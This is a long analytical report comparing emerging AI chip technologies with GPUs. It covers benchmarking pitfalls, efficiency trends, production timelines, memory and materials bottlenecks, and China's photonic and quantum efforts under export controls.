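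Comparisons between chips should use the same numerical precision and models of the same quality. Kashif and colleagues describe a test in which IBM's digital NorthPole chip ran a language model with 4-bit activations (the values that pass between layers), while the GPUs it was compared with used 16-bit ones. Multiplying a 4-bit weight by a 16-bit activation takes roughly four times as much circuitry as multiplying it by a 4-bit one, so part of NorthPole's advantage came from using shorter activations.

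Companies also count operations differently. *A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing* (Brückerhoff-Plückelmann, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2025) lists IBM's 64-core phase-change chip at 9.76 TOPS/W and Lightmatter's photonic processor at 0.81, a twelvefold gap. IBM appears to count each multiply-accumulate as two operations, while Lightmatter appears to count it as one. If so, counting the same way would cut the gap to sixfold. IBM's figure also covers only the analog blocks, so the real gap is probably smaller still.

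New chips should be compared with a chip that buyers can get now. Many startups still compare theirs with the H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's GB300 offers 2.33 times the H100's peak performance per dollar, so a startup that promises three times the H100's figure is offering about 1.3 times the GB300's.

Energy per token on a real model is the best single measure, provided the developer also states the model's accuracy, the number of users and which parts of the machine the figure includes. IBM gave nearly all of this information for its later NorthPole system, which used about one joule per token. Q.ANT, whose photonic chip helped a GPU run a language model in November, gave none of it. Patel and Singh likewise want energy figures based on what a machine delivers in practice, not on its specifications.

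### Neurophos and Extropic under the same rules

Neurophos is aiming for 300 to 350 TOPS/W with its metasurface processor, according to Peddie. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues estimated upper limits for three more common photonic designs, with lasers, converters and amplifiers included. Under generous assumptions, the limits were 15 TOPS/W for microrings, 10 for interferometer meshes and 0.4 for optical crossbars.

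Those estimates assume 8-bit inputs and outputs, while Neurophos quotes its speed at 4 bits. Four fewer bits could cut the energy of a coarse data converter about sixteenfold. Even if every other part also became 16 times more efficient, the highest ceiling would rise only to 240 TOPS/W. Neurophos's much larger array would spread the conversion energy over more arithmetic, so its target is not impossible, but it leaves almost no margin for error.

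The peak figure would also matter little when the chip writes an answer for one user. A 70-billion-weight model takes up 35 gigabytes at 4 bits, and the chip must read all of it for each token. The planned memory speed of 20 trillion bytes a second would therefore limit the chip to about 570 tokens a second, compared with about 96 for the standard 700-watt H100, which reads 3.35 trillion bytes a second. The sixfold gain would come entirely from faster conventional memory. The optics could help with reading long prompts. But if GPUs keep becoming 40% more efficient each year, the company's claimed tenfold lead over a Rubin GPU will have shrunk to about fivefold by 2028, when it expects its first systems.

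Extropic estimated that its noise-based design could generate simple images of clothing with one ten-thousandth of the energy a GPU uses. It rightly compared the two at equal image quality, but the GPU was an A100 from 2020. Extropic plans early access to its Z1 chip in 2027. If GPUs become 40% more energy-efficient each year, the leading chip by then would be about ten times as efficient as the A100, reducing Extropic's advantage to about 1,000-fold. If Extropic's energy estimate is also too low by the factor of ten that its researchers allow for, the advantage falls to about 100-fold.

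A hundredfold gain would still be remarkable, but it would apply only to tiny black-and-white pictures. For colour photographs, Extropic's system needed a conventional neural network, which limited the total gain to about tenfold. A newer GPU would not reduce this gain much, because Extropic's system could run its network on the newer GPU too. Better p-bits would hardly increase it, for the same reason as in the matrix-core example.

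### What shared tests cover

MLPerf, the best-known AI hardware test, comes from the industry consortium MLCommons. Its training test measures how long a system takes to bring a model to a set quality. Its inference test measures how many requests a system can handle while meeting accuracy and response-time limits. In the main category, entrants must run the same model and may not retrain it for inference. This makes the results comparable, but it excludes analog chips that need retraining and spiking or p-bit machines that need different models. These machines can enter an open category, where comparisons are much harder to interpret. Entry is voluntary, power measurements are optional, and the results don't include prices.

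NeuroBench suits neuromorphic chips better. Kashif and colleagues list its tasks, which include classifying images, recognising gestures from event-driven cameras, predicting signals and controlling movement. Developers report accuracy, response time, power and energy per sample, and can test ordinary processors in the same way. But none of the listed tasks uses a large language model, so a good NeuroBench result is weak evidence that a chip could replace a data-centre GPU.

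Newer tests are designed to stay current with the market. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) describes an open-source benchmark that continuously reruns inference tests on hundreds of Nvidia and AMD chips. Artificial Analysis' *Testing inference at all system scales* offers independent measurements of speed, cost and power for systems from a single server up to a cluster. These tests need a finished machine that runs current software, and most alternative computing approaches don't have one.

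The British research agency ARIA is trying to fill that gap with its Scaling Inference Lab. According to ARIA's *Scaling Compute* (2026), the lab plans to build a new experimental rack every six months, run real workloads on it and compare the results with commercial systems. ARIA is spending £50 million on the lab, and the British government added at least £20 million in June 2026. The first three racks test cheaper and older GPUs, mixtures of different accelerators, and optical switches, but not optical arithmetic, which is left for a later rack.

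### How fast GPUs are improving

Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar rose about 49% a year between 2023 and 2025, with a likely range of 36% to 66%. At 49%, it doubles every 1.7 years. It barely rose until mid-2024, then nearly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. These figures are based on peak speed, which breaks one of the rules above. Epoch AI's *AI chips* describes a newer index that also counts memory and the links between chips. On that index, capacity for running AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. GPU systems are therefore improving faster at this work than their arithmetic speed suggests.

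Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) puts the annual gain in energy efficiency at 40%. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), finds that leading chips do about ten times as much computation per watt as they did a decade ago, which works out to a lower rate of 26% a year. The table uses these rates to show how long GPUs would take to catch up with a rival.

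| Rival's lead for the whole machine | Energy, at 40% a year | Energy, at 26% a year | Cost, at 49% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 years | 3 years | 1.7 years |
| 10 times | 7 years | 10 years | 6 years |
| 100 times | 14 years | 20 years | 12 years |

The matrix core was 100 times better, but the machine as a whole was about twice as good, a lead that would last two or three years. That period starts when the designers choose their baseline, so part of it has passed before the chip goes on sale.

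Better software also raises the baseline that a new chip has to beat. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given score on AI benchmarks has fallen five- to tenfold a year, through cheaper hardware, better algorithms and market forces. A new chip can share most of the algorithmic gains if it runs the same models as a GPU, but may miss them if it needs its own models.

### From laboratory chip to volume production

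The ranges below are rough estimates for a chip that a company sells to others. Steps can overlap, so a well-funded team can finish in less time than the totals.

| Step | Digital chip on an existing process | Chip with a new device or material |
|---|---|---|
| From a single device to an array that runs a small network | not needed | 3–5 years |
| A factory process that makes the device reliably | not needed | 2–4 years |
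| Design of the full chip | 1–2 years | 1–2 years |
| First chips, testing and a corrected version | about 1 year | 1–2 years |
| Software and customer trials | about 1 year | 1–2 years |
| Volume production | about 1 year | 1–2 years |
| Total | 4–5 years | 9–17 years |

Google designed, built and deployed its first TPU in 15 months, partly because it was its own customer. EnCharge is a better guide to how long the alternatives may take. Its technology uses no unusual materials, but eight years after the 2018 Princeton chip, the company had published no shipment figures. In 2020, IBM showed that neural networks could tolerate phase-change memory, and in 2023 it had chips running them, but these remain research chips.

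A tenfold lead in energy efficiency would therefore probably disappear before a chip built from a new kind of device reached volume production. Developers can avoid some of the delay by using devices that factories already make, as IBM and Micron did with flash memory.

### What the forecasters expect

The semiconductor industry's main long-range roadmap, the IRDS, has had a chapter on possible successors to CMOS since 2016. The chapter catalogues and evaluates candidate technologies, according to IEEE's *Beyond CMOS*. The roadmap disregards commercial considerations about individual products, so it is a poor guide to when customers will buy chips based on these technologies.

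ARIA's programme, which began in 2024, aims to cut the cost of running large-scale AI more than 1,000-fold. If GPU performance per dollar kept rising 49% a year, GPUs alone would take about 17 years to do that. In *Unlocking AI compute hardware at 1/1000th the cost*, the programme's director, Bramhavar (2023), asked whether the targets were far enough ahead of where industry would be in three to five years. GPU performance per dollar would rise about three- to sevenfold in that time, so even a tenth of ARIA's goal would be a large advance.

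The Swiss foundation GESDA is more optimistic. It expects photonic hardware to become popular for running all kinds of AI models within five years, and to replace conventional hardware in several important tasks within 25. It expects neuromorphic computing to dominate AI for robots within ten years and to become the basis of AI in general within 25. Five years looks much too soon for photonics, since no photonic company has published the energy per token of a full language model. The ten-year forecast for robots is more plausible because neuromorphic chips already do well on small control tasks.

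Jon Peddie, an industry analyst, expects neither photonic nor neuromorphic chips to displace Nvidia before 2028. He thinks Nvidia's use of Groq's technology has given it three to five years before the memory wall forces a bigger change. In his view, photonic coprocessors will be widely adopted when data-centre operators have to choose between them and a new power substation. He compares a 30-watt coprocessor with a GPU that draws 700 to 1,000 watts, but leaves out the power drawn by the GPU and memory that would have to work beside the coprocessor.

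Epoch AI's computing trends indicate the scale a new kind of chip would have to match, though Epoch AI does not forecast the alternatives. Its *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the computing used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and Epoch AI expects current trends to continue to 2030. The largest known AI data centre has computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million H100s.

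### Niche, helper or replacement

When photonic chips will arrive depends on the role they would fill. A niche product has to beat a GPU at one job for one kind of buyer. A supplementary chip takes over part of the work inside a GPU system, as Groq's chips do for Nvidia. To replace GPUs in frontier training, meaning the training of the most capable models, a photonic machine would have to do the whole job at enormous scale.

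The table gives a judgement for each technology, based on the evidence in this and earlier sections. It rates readiness for running AI models in data centres from 1 (an observed principle) to 9 (routine use). Level 4 is a working laboratory demonstration, and level 7 is a prototype in real operating conditions.

| Technology | Readiness | Niche use | Helper beside GPUs | Frontier training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
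| Digital in-memory | 7 | now | 2027–2030 | unlikely before 2035 |
| Analog in-memory | 5 | 2027–2029 | early 2030s | unlikely before 2040 |
| Photonic | 5 | now, in small numbers | 2028–2033 | unlikely before the late 2030s |
| Neuromorphic | 4 | now, in sensors | mid-2030s | no demonstrated route |
| Noise-based | 3–4 | 2028–2032 | mid-2030s, with new models | no demonstrated route |
| Reversible | 3 | early 2030s | late 2030s | unlikely before 2040 |
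| Superconducting | 3 | 2030s | late 2030s | unlikely before 2040 |
| Quantum | 3 | 2030s, for scientific data | late 2030s, for scientific data | no demonstrated route |
| Living cells | 2 | now, in brain and drug research | no demonstrated route | no demonstrated route |

The dates for helper chips are the least certain, since one good product could bring them forward by years. A helper chip can be useful without running every operation, because it can leave long-term storage, arithmetic it does poorly and most of the software to the GPU. An obvious first use is reading long prompts, which keeps large arrays busy.

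New kinds of chips are much further from being useful for frontier training. Training requires updating the weights constantly and accurately, and a slightly inaccurate chip may waste a run costing hundreds of millions of dollars. Bramhavar found that the vast majority of AI hardware research concerned inference rather than training. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) suggests using analog chips for inference or limited fine-tuning while conventional accelerators do the full training.

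Volume is another obstacle. Supplying 1% of the largest data centre's computing power would take 15,000 chips as fast as an H100. Meta expects to have a site with the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, according to Epoch AI. A data centre of about a gigawatt takes around two years to build, so its owner needs to be confident in a chip well before the first training run. Owners are unlikely to have that confidence in any alternative chip this decade.

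### Could AI speed this up?

AI could bring all of these dates forward, but as with the matrix core, speeding up one part of the work can save at most the time spent on that part. Suppose a new device needs 12 years to reach volume production, and half of that time is spent on design, simulation and software. If AI made that half ten times faster, the total would fall to 6 + 0.6 = 6.6 years. The other six years would still be spent making test chips, testing how long devices last, improving factory yields and building production lines. AI can suggest better experiments and reduce the number of failed ones, but a batch of advanced chips still takes months to make.

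Photonics could gain more from AI design tools than most computing paradigms, because its design software is less mature than the software for digital chips and has more room to improve. Zhu and colleagues describe AI tools that simulate optical components quickly, and others that search for component shapes that produce the behaviour a designer wants.

GPU designers can use AI too. If it raised their yearly efficiency gains from 40% to 80%, a tenfold lead over GPUs would last about four years instead of seven. Analog and photonic chips compete with GPUs to run the same models, so faster research could leave the gap between them about the same.

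Noise-based and spiking machines might benefit more, because they lack good models as well as good hardware. Researchers can look for such models by running simulations on GPUs, without waiting for new chips to be made. An AI system that ran thousands of these experiments might find a language model that suits p-bits or spikes, or strong evidence that none of the obvious designs work.

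## Would new kinds of chips still need the most advanced factories and memory?

Most existing alternative chips were made in factories several generations behind those that make Nvidia's newest GPUs. Foundries began using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography at around the 7 nm node, so chips at 12 nm or older nodes are made without it.

| Kind of machine | Node of published chips | EUV | Where the numbers are stored | Packaging | Special inputs |
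|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital in-memory | 12 nm (NorthPole) | no | on the chip | ordinary | none |
| Analog in-memory | 12 to 65 nm | no | weights in the array, users' caches elsewhere | ordinary, or logic bonded to flash | resistive or phase-change materials in some designs |
| Photonic | 12 nm control chips (Lightmatter), with much coarser optics | no | electronic memory | advanced | lasers or LEDs |
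| Neuromorphic | 22 nm (SpiNNaker2, Darwin 3), Intel 4 (Loihi 2) | Loihi 2 only | mostly on the chip | ordinary | none |
| Reversible | 22 nm (Ice River) | no | no full memory system yet | ordinary | none |
| Noise-based | standard CMOS | depends on the node | on the chip, plus a digital partner | ordinary | none |
| Superconducting | niobium circuits, mostly 150 nm or coarser | no | ordinary memory outside the coldest stage | inside a refrigerator | cooling to about 4 kelvin |
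| Quantum, with superconducting qubits | far coarser than modern transistors | no | separate ordinary computers | inside a refrigerator | helium-3 |

Optical parts don't need the finest printing because the wavelength of light sets their size. A microring is about 10 micrometres across, according to *AI-on-Chip Systems*. Lightmatter and Lightelligence both used standard CMOS methods to make their optical and electronic chips, according to Dumé (2025) in *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers*. Neurophos says its metasurface contains only materials that silicon foundries already use (xpu.pub's *Neurophos Tulkas T100 Server*).

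Loihi 2 is the exception. Intel made it on Intel 4, its first process to use EUV lithography. An advanced process suits a digital chip that keeps its weights in on-chip memory, because smaller memory cells let each chip hold more of them.

### The electronics around the new part

Photonic processors still contain a lot of ordinary electronics. Lightmatter's package has six chips, and *Integrated photonic neuromorphic computing* (2025) describes how the company stacked its photonic cores with 12 nm digital control chips. Hua, Divita and Yu's *An integrated large-scale photonic accelerator with ultralow latency* (2025) explains that Lightelligence put logic, memory and control on a separate electronic chip and joined it to the optics with advanced packaging. Neurophos plans to put three kinds of chip in one package, which Yole Group's *Can metamaterials revolutionize optical computing* lists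 as the metasurface, a silicon photonics chip from a specialist process, and a digital chip with its own SRAM. Photonic computing therefore still depends on advanced packaging, where TSMC is the main supplier.

Not all of the electronics need the newest process node. Data converters gain least from smaller transistors, because thermal noise sets the energy needed for a precise reading. Digital logic gains much more, so staying at 12 nm makes it less efficient.

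Even a chip that connects to HBM can be made without EUV. Nvidia's V100, a 12 nm GPU from 2017, had HBM, though it read only 0.9 trillion bytes a second, compared with 3.35 trillion for the H100. Neurophos wants 20 trillion bytes a second, which would probably require a much newer chip. Conventional chips can avoid EUV too, as Nvidia's A100 did on TSMC's 7 nm process.

### Storing a large model

HBM is harder to avoid than EUV because a model's weights have to be stored somewhere. The version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights, for example, takes up 70 gigabytes at 8 bits per weight.

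| Storage | Published capacity | Needed to hold the weights |
|---|---|---|
| HBM4 | 36 GB per stack | 2 stacks |
| IBM and Micron's analog flash | 4.8 million weights per mm² | 17 chips of the largest printable size |
| Groq's on-chip memory | 500 MB per chip | 140 chips |
| NorthPole's on-chip memory | 224 MB per chip | 313 chips |
| Lightmatter's photonic cores | 16,384 weights per core | 4.3 million cores |

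The flash figure makes the analog design look slightly better than it is, because its weights are less precise than 8 bits. The NorthPole figure is also too low for a working system. IBM used 84 chips for a model whose weights alone would fit on 18, partly to make room for users' caches.

Photonic cores compute but store almost nothing. At the 14 × 24.96 mm size Dumé gives, each Lightmatter core holds 47 weights per square millimetre, so the machine has to keep reloading weights from electronic memory. Optical phase-change cells could eventually hold more weights, but *Towards Topology-Aware Very Large-Scale Photonic AI Accelerators* notes that these cells still wear out and are hard to set precisely.

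The parameter density reported for one optical chip probably overstates how large a model it could hold. *Emerging integrated photonic neural network technologies for artificial intelligence* cites the chip as having about 400 million trainable parameters per square millimetre. At that density, Llama 3 would fit in 175 square millimetres. But each parameter would have only a 50 × 50 nm square, so the parameters are probably pixels in an etched pattern. A pixel does much less than an independent weight, and the factory would fix the pattern permanently. The researchers tested the chip on small image tasks such as recognising handwritten digits.

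Analog flash could plausibly store the weights instead of HBM, but the key-value cache would remain in HBM. This version of Llama 3 stores 163,840 numbers for every token of a conversation, or about 0.33 megabytes at 16 bits. An 8,000-token conversation therefore takes 2.6 gigabytes, and 27 of them take up as much memory as the weights.

Memory speed is a bigger problem than memory size. At 50 tokens a second, rereading the cache takes about 130 billion bytes a second per user, or 3.5 trillion for 27 users, which is slightly more than an H100's HBM can deliver. A laptop with one user could manage with ordinary memory, writing up to 26 tokens a second at the 68 billion bytes a second of EnCharge's module. A data centre with many users would still need HBM or something equally fast, unless developers adopt models with much smaller caches, such as the one that ran on Loihi 2.

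### What avoiding HBM would be worth

The 2026 memory shortage shows how expensive this dependence can be. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* cites Counterpoint's estimate that revenue from DRAM, the type of memory chip stacked to make HBM, rose 369% in a year to nearly $200 billion in the third quarter. Shipments grew only about 4%, so the average price rose to about 4.5 times its level a year earlier.

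HBM buyers face a similar price rise. *HBM4 Prices Set to Double for AI Chip Makers by 2027* (Hart, 2026) cites a Korean newspaper report that a 36-gigabyte stack could go from $600 to $1,300 in 2027. *HBM prices set to double in 2027* (Han, 2026) had already reported that industry sources expected prices to more than double.

SK hynix's planned plants are unlikely to ease memory shortages until at least late 2027, according to CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*. Masters (2026), in *AI Has Rewritten the Semiconductor Memory Cycle*, expects no real rebalancing of the memory market before 2028.

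Nvidia's Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of HBM4, or eight of these stacks, which would cost $4,800 at the lower price and $10,400 at the higher one. A rival that did the same job without HBM could therefore save up to about $10,000 per GPU. Neurophos's processor would need even more HBM than Nvidia's. It is supposed to carry 768 gigabytes, and the 22 stacks would cost about $28,600 at the higher price, more than a whole H100 cost in 2025.

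Replacing HBM with on-chip memory costs more than buying HBM at shortage prices. About 60 chips of NorthPole's size fit on a wafer, so 313 of them take just over five wafers. If a 12 nm wafer costs $4,000, the silicon alone comes to about $21,000, even if every chip works. The two HBM stacks would cost $2,600. HBM prices would have to rise another eightfold or so for on-chip memory to match them on storage cost alone, although the on-chip design is also faster and includes the arithmetic circuits.

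Switching to ordinary memory would do little to reduce dependence on the three HBM makers, which also produce most of the world's DRAM. Flash has more suppliers, but Masters expects it to remain in short supply through 2027, and IBM's partner in the analog flash design is Micron, one of those three firms.

Optical links can make better use of scarce HBM, but they don't remove the need for it. *Photonic Fabric Platform for AI Accelerators* (Ding and Diep, 2025) describes a design from the American company Celestial AI that replaces an HBM stack beside the processor with an optical connection to a shared memory pool of up to 32 terabytes. This gets around the limited space along the processor's edge, but the pool still contains HBM as well as ordinary memory.

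Availability may matter more than price. Micron has sold its entire 2026 HBM output, according to Hart. When HBM supply limits how many accelerators can be built, chips that don't use it add computing power that would otherwise be unavailable at any price. A country that cannot get HBM at all would have even more reason to accept 313 old-node chips in place of two HBM stacks.

### Lasers and optical materials

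Silicon emits light very poorly, so most photonic chips need lasers made of another material, usually indium phosphide. Two American companies, Lumentum and Coherent, hold most of the world's capacity for making indium phosphide devices, and Nvidia has invested $2 billion in each (James 2026, *Lumentum CEO warns of impending bottleneck on critical material*). In July, supply was about 30% short of demand.

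The lasers are built on wafers from a different small group of companies. Compound Semiconductor's *AI optics*, citing an October 2026 study by Yole Group, lists Japan's Sumitomo and JX, the American company AXT and China's Vital Materials. AXT makes its wafers in China, and Semiconductor Today's *AXT announces long-term InP supply agreement with Lumentum* reports that Lumentum has reserved capacity there until the end of 2031.

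China has required government approval for every indium phosphide shipment since February 2025. Partly as a result, the price of a 6-inch wafer rose about 70% in two years, to roughly $4,000. *Long-term contracts tie up InP capacity due to data center optics demand* (Liu, 2026) reports that Beijing has recently eased some of these controls. Even so, *Inside the indium phosphide squeeze and the optical boom* (Uko, 2026) still described supply as tightly constrained in late November. The industry's nominal capacity is about twice what it needs, but defects, licence delays and long-term contracts leave too few wafers for sale. Yole's analysts expect the shortage to last two to three years.

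Nearly all of this demand comes from optical links between chips, and photonic computing would need very little by comparison. Lightmatter's processor uses 1.6 watts of light, which 16 lasers of 0.1 watts each could supply. Matching the peak arithmetic of 15,000 H100s, about 1% of the largest AI data centre, would take roughly 96,000 of these processors and 1.5 million lasers. If each laser occupies half a square millimetre, a 6-inch wafer yields about 35,000, so fewer than 100 wafers would be enough even if half the lasers failed. Wafer controls would therefore do little to stop a determined buyer from building photonic computers at this scale. The firms that can turn wafers into good lasers are a stronger chokepoint, although Microsoft's optical machine uses LEDs instead of lasers.

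Some photonic chips, including Q.ANT's, use thin films of lithium niobate, a crystal whose optical properties change quickly when a voltage is applied. NanoLN, a Chinese company, is a leading supplier of wafers coated with these films, so any leverage over their supply may belong to the Chinese government.

Photonic foundries are a weaker chokepoint than advanced logic foundries. GlobalFoundries, TSMC and Tower Semiconductor all offer silicon photonics. Because optical parts can be made with coarser printing, other factories with older equipment could adopt the process, though making those parts reliable takes years of tuning.

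### Refrigerators and helium

Computers that run at very low temperatures need specialised cooling equipment, but AI would mostly need the less scarce kind. Superconducting logic runs at about 4 kelvin, which ordinary liquid helium can reach. The European industrial-gas companies Linde and Air Liquide build the largest helium cooling plants.

Superconducting qubits need to be hundreds of times colder, and that takes helium-3, a rare form of helium. PostQuantum's *Helium-3 and Quantum Computing's Coldest Problem* explains that almost all of it comes from the decay of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that governments produced for nuclear weapons. The US government separates helium-3 at a single site in South Carolina, and Canada extracts some from power reactors. Nobody can speed up the decay, which is fixed at about 5.6% of the tritium a year.

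PostQuantum cites estimates that 22,000 to 30,000 litres of helium-3 are produced each year, while demand is 40,000 to 60,000 litres, with stockpiles covering the difference. A large refrigerator from Bluefors, the Finnish company that makes most of the world's supply of these refrigerators, holds about 40 litres. If all the gas produced went to quantum computing, even the lower production estimate could fill 550 of them a year. The gas circulates in a sealed loop, so each refrigerator needs only one filling, which costs about $100,000 at bulk prices, plus enough to replace any leaks.

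Bluefors has agreed to buy up to 10,000 litres of helium-3 a year between 2028 and 2037 from Interlune, a startup that plans to mine the gas on the Moon (The Quantum Insider, *Bluefors Enters Deal to Secure Lunar Helium-3 Supply From Interlune*, 2025). Magnetic refrigerators may reduce the need for helium-3 sooner. PostQuantum describes a system from early 2026 that stays below 30 thousandths of a kelvin without it, though the system's wiring serves only five qubits. Quantum computers built from trapped ions or neutral atoms don't need helium-3, so a government that restricted the gas would slow only some quantum programmes.

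## How far has China got with alternative chips under sanctions?

China has more reason than most countries to want AI chips that need neither EUV nor HBM, because US export controls restrict what it can buy. Chinese companies and universities have built photonic, analog, neuromorphic and quantum machines. Some are on sale, but in quantities far too small to replace GPUs. So far, China's AI industry has benefited from photonics mainly through optical links between conventional chips.

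### Government plans and the Shanghai laboratory

In its October 2025 recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan, the Communist Party called for extraordinary measures to achieve breakthroughs in integrated circuits. It listed quantum technology separately, among the industries it hopes will drive future growth. Elias Huber writes in *Export Controls Accelerate China's Quantum Supply Chain*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, that many Chinese policy documents treat quantum as a "future industry", while US policy treats it as a matter of national security. This gives little reason to think the Chinese government sees quantum computers as a way round chip controls. It appears to be tackling the shortage of conventional chips directly.

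Photonic computing has a closer connection to the chip shortage. On 10 June 2026, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Lightelligence, the company behind the PACE processor, opened the Shanghai Key Laboratory of Integrated Photonic Computing Chips and Systems. *Facing US chip curbs, China launches photonics lab to power AI* (Jiang, 2026) reports that it is China's first photonic computing centre run jointly by a university and industry. The laboratory will work on chip designs, optical components, ways to combine them with silicon, and related algorithms and applications.

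The laboratory's director, Zou Weiwen, called photonic computing an important route to breakthroughs in computing power, but said that researchers must solve fundamental scientific problems before the chips can reach their theoretical performance. Lightelligence says it still has to make its optical matrices larger and adapt its software and hardware to each other. It also expects difficulty with manufacturing yield and cautious customers.

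One laboratory is weak evidence for Stan's view that Beijing sees light-based chips as a strategic way around US controls, especially since "Shanghai Key Laboratory" is a city-level title, not a national one.

### What Lightelligence sells

Lightelligence, whose legal name is Shanghai Xizhi Technology, listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange on 28 April 2026. Yicai Global's *China's Xizhi Tech Pops in Hong Kong Trading Debut* reports that the shares closed 384% above their offer price, valuing the company at about $10.4 billion. That was more than 600 times its 2025 revenue of 106 million yuan, or about $16 million (Caixin Global, *Optical Interconnect Maker Lightelligence Files for Hong Kong IPO*, 2026). A strategist told China Daily (2026) that investors valued the company's technological lead, although it had yet to generate meaningful revenue or profit.

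Shanghai Xizhi Technology makes most of its money from optical links. The figures below, in millions of yuan, come from its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026).

| | January–June 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales of optical links | 16.2 | 60.7 |
| Sales of optical computing | 4.6 | 19.1 |
| Other income, including government grants | 52.9 | 120.6 |
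| Research and development spending | 154.5 | 349.7 |

Optical computing sales quadrupled, but only to 19.1 million yuan (about $2.8 million), roughly the price of 108 H100s. Other income was larger than all sales, and the company attributes its growth mainly to government grants. Investment funds backed by the Shanghai and Beijing city governments also own small stakes. The state is therefore paying for a good part of this work, though the grants may support optical links as well as optical computing.

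The reported loss of 3.26 billion yuan makes the business look worse than it is. About 2.92 billion of that was an accounting change in the value of investors' shares, which cost the company no cash.

Lightelligence's market share depends on which suppliers are counted. Caixin Global gives it 1.4% of Chinese sales of optical links that join GPUs into one tightly connected unit. KrASIA's *Lightelligence nears Hong Kong IPO with optical AI infrastructure push* gives it 88.3%, but only among independent suppliers. If both figures are right, independent suppliers hold about 1.6% of the market, and companies that build links for their own systems presumably hold the rest.

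The links are already in large-scale use. In July 2026 Lightelligence announced that its optical switches connected a working cluster of several thousand GPUs. Its computing products are at a much earlier stage. PACE 2, on sale since March 2025, went mostly to universities, research institutes and companies running trials. Lightelligence has since put the chip in a compact machine called LightCube, which it describes as the first optical computer to run stably for long periods in everyday use. The first LightCubes run the door-access system at the company's offices, which is some evidence of reliability, though a door system needs very little computing.

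PACE 3 is Lightelligence's first PACE chip designed for large AI models. Its optical part has come back from the factory. The company has sent the electronic part to be made and planned to give customers samples in the first half of 2027. Lightelligence says its computing cards will work alongside GPUs, and it expects optical and electronic computing to coexist on a large scale only after about 2035. GESDA expects photonic hardware to become popular much sooner, within five years.

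New US rules announced in late 2024 led Lightelligence to move later projects to Chinese foundries. The company says these foundries broadly meet its present and future needs, and that the move caused no serious disruption. This is plausible because its optical chips do not need an advanced process.

### The hundredfold claims

In July 2026 a Peking University team published the work behind the headline about a 100-fold faster optical chip. The system connects FPGAs, chips whose circuits users can reconfigure, through an optical transceiver that carries 400 gigabits a second. Zhang reports that AI models spread across these chips ran more than 100 times faster and used one-ninth of the usual computing resources.

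Better links can produce such a gain without faster arithmetic. If a system spends 99% of its time moving data between chips, eliminating that time would make it 100 times faster. A GPU cluster with good links spends much less of its time on this, so it would gain far less. The researchers also used algorithms designed for their links, which probably account for part of the improvement.

Other Chinese machines have attracted similarly large claims, and most of the claims rest on narrow comparisons.

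| Institution | Machine | Claim | Basis of the claim | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightelligence | PACE, photonic | About 100 times faster than a GPU | Measured on one kind of small optimisation problem | Successor on sale |
| Peking University | Linked FPGAs | Over 100 times faster | Measured on models spread across several chips | Laboratory system |
| Peking University | Analog equation solver | 1,000 times faster than an H100 | Projected, and relative to one of the H100's thousands of cores | Laboratory circuit; Anatrix has a related chip |
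| Chinese Academy of Sciences | SpikingBrain, a spiking model | Over 100 times faster to start answering | Partly extrapolated, for a prompt of four million tokens | Runs on GPUs |
| Zhejiang University | Darwin Monkey, neuromorphic | World's largest by neuron count | A count of neurons, with no speed comparison | Research machine |

None of these results shows a Chinese alternative chip running a large language model faster or more cheaply than a current GPU.

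China leads by one commercial measure. According to Tiger Brokers' *Xi Zhi Technology Passes Hong Kong Exchange Hearing*, the consultancy Frost & Sullivan ranks Lightelligence first in the world for total shipments of optical computing chips. But the market is tiny, with Chinese sales of all optical computing products reaching only 63.7 million yuan (about $9 million) in 2025.

### Quantum suppliers

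Quantum computing is a test of whether export controls can help local suppliers develop faster. The United States tightened its controls in September 2024 to cover important components as well as whole machines. Huber argues that this gave Chinese suppliers the customers they had lacked.

Before the controls, Chinese laboratories could buy from established foreign companies and had little reason to risk unproven local equipment. Once they could no longer rely on those companies, they had to buy locally and help their new suppliers improve. Chinese suppliers could also repair equipment on site, while a foreign product might have to go back to Europe or the United States. The supply chain for this equipment was easier to replace than the one for advanced chips because it is shallower and less specialised.

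Huber cites Chinese companies that now supply dilution refrigerators, which cool superconducting qubits, and the microwave connections that such machines need. Precilaser, a Chinese company whose lasers are used in quantum experiments, has exported nearly 100 sets to Harvard University, which suggests that at least some Chinese equipment can compete abroad.

It is less clear that the controls caused this. Huber writes that strong government support had laid the foundations years earlier, and that the United States had signalled possible quantum controls as early as 2018. China's Quantum Internet Industry Alliance, which now has more than 90 members, dates from 2022, two years before the broad controls. Huber also accepts that the controls disrupted China's access to hardware and the development of its talent, and temporarily slowed progress. Chinese suppliers still have few international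 patents, and China's large technology companies have mostly left the field.

Huber's account makes it likely that the controls sped up the switch to local suppliers, but it does not show how much China lost in the meantime. A stronger test, which Huber does not offer, would compare Chinese refrigerators with foreign ones on price, reliability and cooling power, before and after the controls.

The lesson may not carry over to AI chips, because replacing an EUV machine is much harder than moving an optical chip to another foundry. A fully Chinese quantum computer would not do much for AI by 2030 either.

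### What could change by 2030

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note from December 2026, estimates how much more computing power the United States will have than Chinese firms, counting the chips those firms rent abroad. In one scenario, Washington makes deals with Beijing that let Chinese firms use American chips through US cloud companies. In the other, it strictly enforces controls on smuggling and remote access and withdraws licences to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China. The table gives the estimated American lead in 2030 under each scenario.

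| US policy | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Deals with Beijing | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

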